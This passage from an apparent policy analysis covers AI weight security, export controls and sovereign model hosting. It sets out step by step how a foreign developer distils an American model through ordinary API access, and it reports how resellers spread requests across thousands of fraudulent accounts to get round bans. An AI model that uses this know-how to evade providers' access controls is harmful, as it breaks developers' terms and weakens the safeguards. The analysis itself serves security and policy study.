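The stronger objection is that restrictions do harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that people who cannot get models through supervised channels turn to offshore providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can see what they are doing. This is plausible for a ban on open models, the paper's main subject, but less convincing for restrictions on closed weights, because most foreign customers can still lawfully use a closed model through an API.

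In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to US officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It wanted safeguards to depend on a model's capability, users and deployment, not on whether its weights are public. It also said that most people would reach the largest open models through specialised cloud companies, which can check customers, keep logs and limit use. A regulator could work through those companies even if a model's weights had leaked publicly, without an export rule for weights.

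Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on models may eventually fail, as controls on encryption did. But they argue that the controls would fail slowly, and that a country shut out for months or years would suffer real harm in the meantime. The delay would also hold back attackers who had not stolen a copy of the model.

### Copies that Washington cannot switch off

Allies outside the 18 countries favoured by the Diffusion Rule strongly criticised it. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 then cut off those 18 too. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president responded that Europe's governments could not rely on a model if another country might cut them off from one day to the next.

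Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and still kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no assurance was fully credible.

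Countries have built their own satellites, but few can afford to build a frontier model, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep weights that they can run themselves. They recommend storing an open-weight model locally, buying enough hardware to serve it and regularly practising the switch from the American service. They estimate the hardware would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Relying on a hosting site would not be enough, because a government can close a download channel as easily as an API. They also cite a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directing American national security agencies to use several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

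This advice is sensible for a government that fears losing access, but it makes weights harder to keep secret. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future ones, so some governments will probably ask American developers for a copy of a closed model to host in their own countries. Agreeing creates another site that thieves can attack, but a developer that refuses may lose the customer and gives that government a stronger motive to steal the weights.

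BIS designed its 2025 security conditions for copies held abroad, and it could reinstate them without the country tiers that angered allies. A foreign government could then hold a licensed copy if it capped outgoing data, vetted its staff and let assessors in. Some governments would accept such terms. The United Arab Emirates has already agreed to American export conditions and to limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI campus. Washington would have to accept that it could not switch the copy off, which is the reason a foreign government would want one.

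## Distillation of US models: losing capability without losing weights

A foreign developer can acquire many of an American model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It can distil the model by training its own model on the American model's answers, or steal the American laboratory's methods. Keeping weights perfectly secret would therefore delay rivals but not keep a capability exclusive to its developer for long.

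### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the one they are training the student. The student has usually already learned language and general knowledge from ordinary text. The copier then takes these steps:

1. It opens accounts with the teacher's developer or buys access from a reseller.
2. It writes thousands of varied requests that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing errors in a program.
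3. It collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
4. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
5. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining requests and answers.

All contact with the teacher goes through the API, so the copier needs only the access an ordinary customer has.

In the last step, the student predicts each word of the teacher's answer from the words before it. Its error on a word is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word the teacher used. If p is 20%, the error is 1.61, and if p is 90%, it is 0.11. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written. A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the other words. An outsider usually sees only the words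 the teacher chose, so the outsider's student learns less from each answer.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and also had Claude grade answers so that a student could learn by trial and error. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

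A small distillation project needs few answers from the model it copies. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one such project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

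### What the copier gets and what it still needs

Distillation works best for skills that a copier can ask about and check, such as coding, mathematics and the use of software tools. It works badly for anything the copier didn't think to ask or the API wouldn't answer. For example, a copier that asks Fable 5 about cyberattacks may get its answers from the weaker Opus 4.8. This protection is incomplete because skill at attacking software comes partly from general coding skill. Anthropic warns that the student model is also unlikely to pick up the teacher's safeguards.

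The copier still has to build a good model of its own. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to three Chinese firms produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 30 trillion or so that might go into training a large model from scratch. The answers can improve such a model, but they can't replace the rest of its training, which takes thousands of chips and experienced engineers. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

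At an assumed $25 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens of answers would cost only $800,000. They would take up about 130 gigabytes, roughly an eighth of the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A limit on outgoing data can stop someone from copying the weights but not from distilling the model, because distillation uses only the text that the developer is selling.

### The accusations of February and September 2026

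In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

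Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check these links without Anthropic's logs. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

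In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

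The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for about eighteen days in total when Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July, so its answers probably influenced only the last stages of training.

Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile. Their list of the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. Their list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. These problems are a reason not to rely on the lists for exact dates, but they don't refute the main accusation, which fits what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported.

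The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could work better than bans, because a copier may not notice them and switch accounts. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it, and would have no ban to appeal.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

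At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials responded to an earlier American complaint by saying that distillation is a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The officials are right about distillation itself, which is not illegal, but Anthropic is complaining about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese models. But those are open models, which their developers released for others to use.

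Sources disagree more about how much distillation has helped. The three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they give, and neither has published the most useful comparison, between the same model trained with and without answers from US models.

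Distillation can supply only a small share of training data, which suggests that it is not the main source of these models' general ability. But it transfers skills, such as coding, that customers pay for and many tests measure. It therefore probably explains much of how quickly Chinese developers match a new skill in American models, but not how they built models good enough to learn it.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that this progress may not last. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he expected American companies to get better at detecting distillation. That could slow the copiers, though their models would keep the skills they had already learned.

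### Stealing the methods

A rival can also steal the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that stole methods 16 months ahead of its own would need a quarter as much computing power to build an equally good model.

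Stolen methods could therefore make up for a shortage of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. At the rate RAND cites, about 23 months of progress in methods would make up for that sevenfold gap. Theft probably couldn't achieve more than this, because Chinese developers already know many of the best methods from published research and their own work.

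Methods are harder to keep secret than weights. The weights are a huge file that a laboratory can keep on a few guarded servers. A method may be in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of dozens of researchers, and a single sentence may be enough to reveal it. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and limits on outgoing data don't stop anyone from discussing a method at a conference. The intruder who got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took this kind of information. Axios reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

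Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain such insights. The experts they consulted thought spying through people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people understand the whole system. At the highest levels, a laboratory would also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. That would probably slow research more than guarding weights does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another. A company might therefore reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 but its methods only at level 2.

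These defences have to come on top of security for the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. It counts from the date a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had followed. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release.

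Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete, with the best closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. The gap used to be wider. Zhang cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year.

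The lag is longer for cyberattacks. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. All these figures are rough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests to compare models over several years, since every test reflects the period when it was designed.

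Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind on Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is not among the companies accused of distillation, so we would expect a gap like this if distillation had helped Moonshot. But the gap is only weak evidence, because the two companies differ in many other ways.

### Whether a lead of a few months is worth guarding

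If open-weight models will match a closed one within months anyway, an air-gapped network and a rule that nobody may work alone seem like a heavy burden for a short delay. Criminals can also do a lot with models that trail the best closed ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

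This is a strong objection to any rule meant to keep a capability scarce for years, because such a rule would fail even if nobody stole the weights. It is a much weaker objection to rules meant to buy time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes about eleven weeks to repair on every user's machine, so a lag of six or seven months allows more than two rounds of repairs. A thief who had the weights on launch day could start attacking before the first round was finished.

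Theft also gives a different result from the slower routes:

| | Weight theft | Distillation | Theft of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | An exact copy | Selected skills | Knowledge of how to build a similar model |
| Delay before use | Hours or days once the file is out | Weeks or months of training | Usually months of training |
| Chips needed | Dozens | Often thousands, including those for building the student | Often thousands |
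| Possible without API access | Yes | No | Yes |

Only an AI developer can make much use of distillation or stolen methods, but a criminal group with a few dozen rented chips can use stolen weights. Whoever steals the weights also gets any abilities that the model's original developer has not yet noticed.

The objection is weakest for models that the public cannot use, because an outsider cannot distil a model without getting answers from it. Estimates of the lag also compare public models with each other, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release. Someone who stole the weights at the start would be six months ahead of everyone relying on open models. The lead could be longer after an unusually large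 advance such as Mythos Preview.

Weight theft would also make distillation easier. A rival could run the stolen model on its own machines and train a student model on all the word probabilities it produces, without facing account bans, classifiers or altered answers. A government that wanted to hide the theft could then let a domestic company publish the student as its own work. Other developers might see only an open-weight model that had caught up unusually fast.
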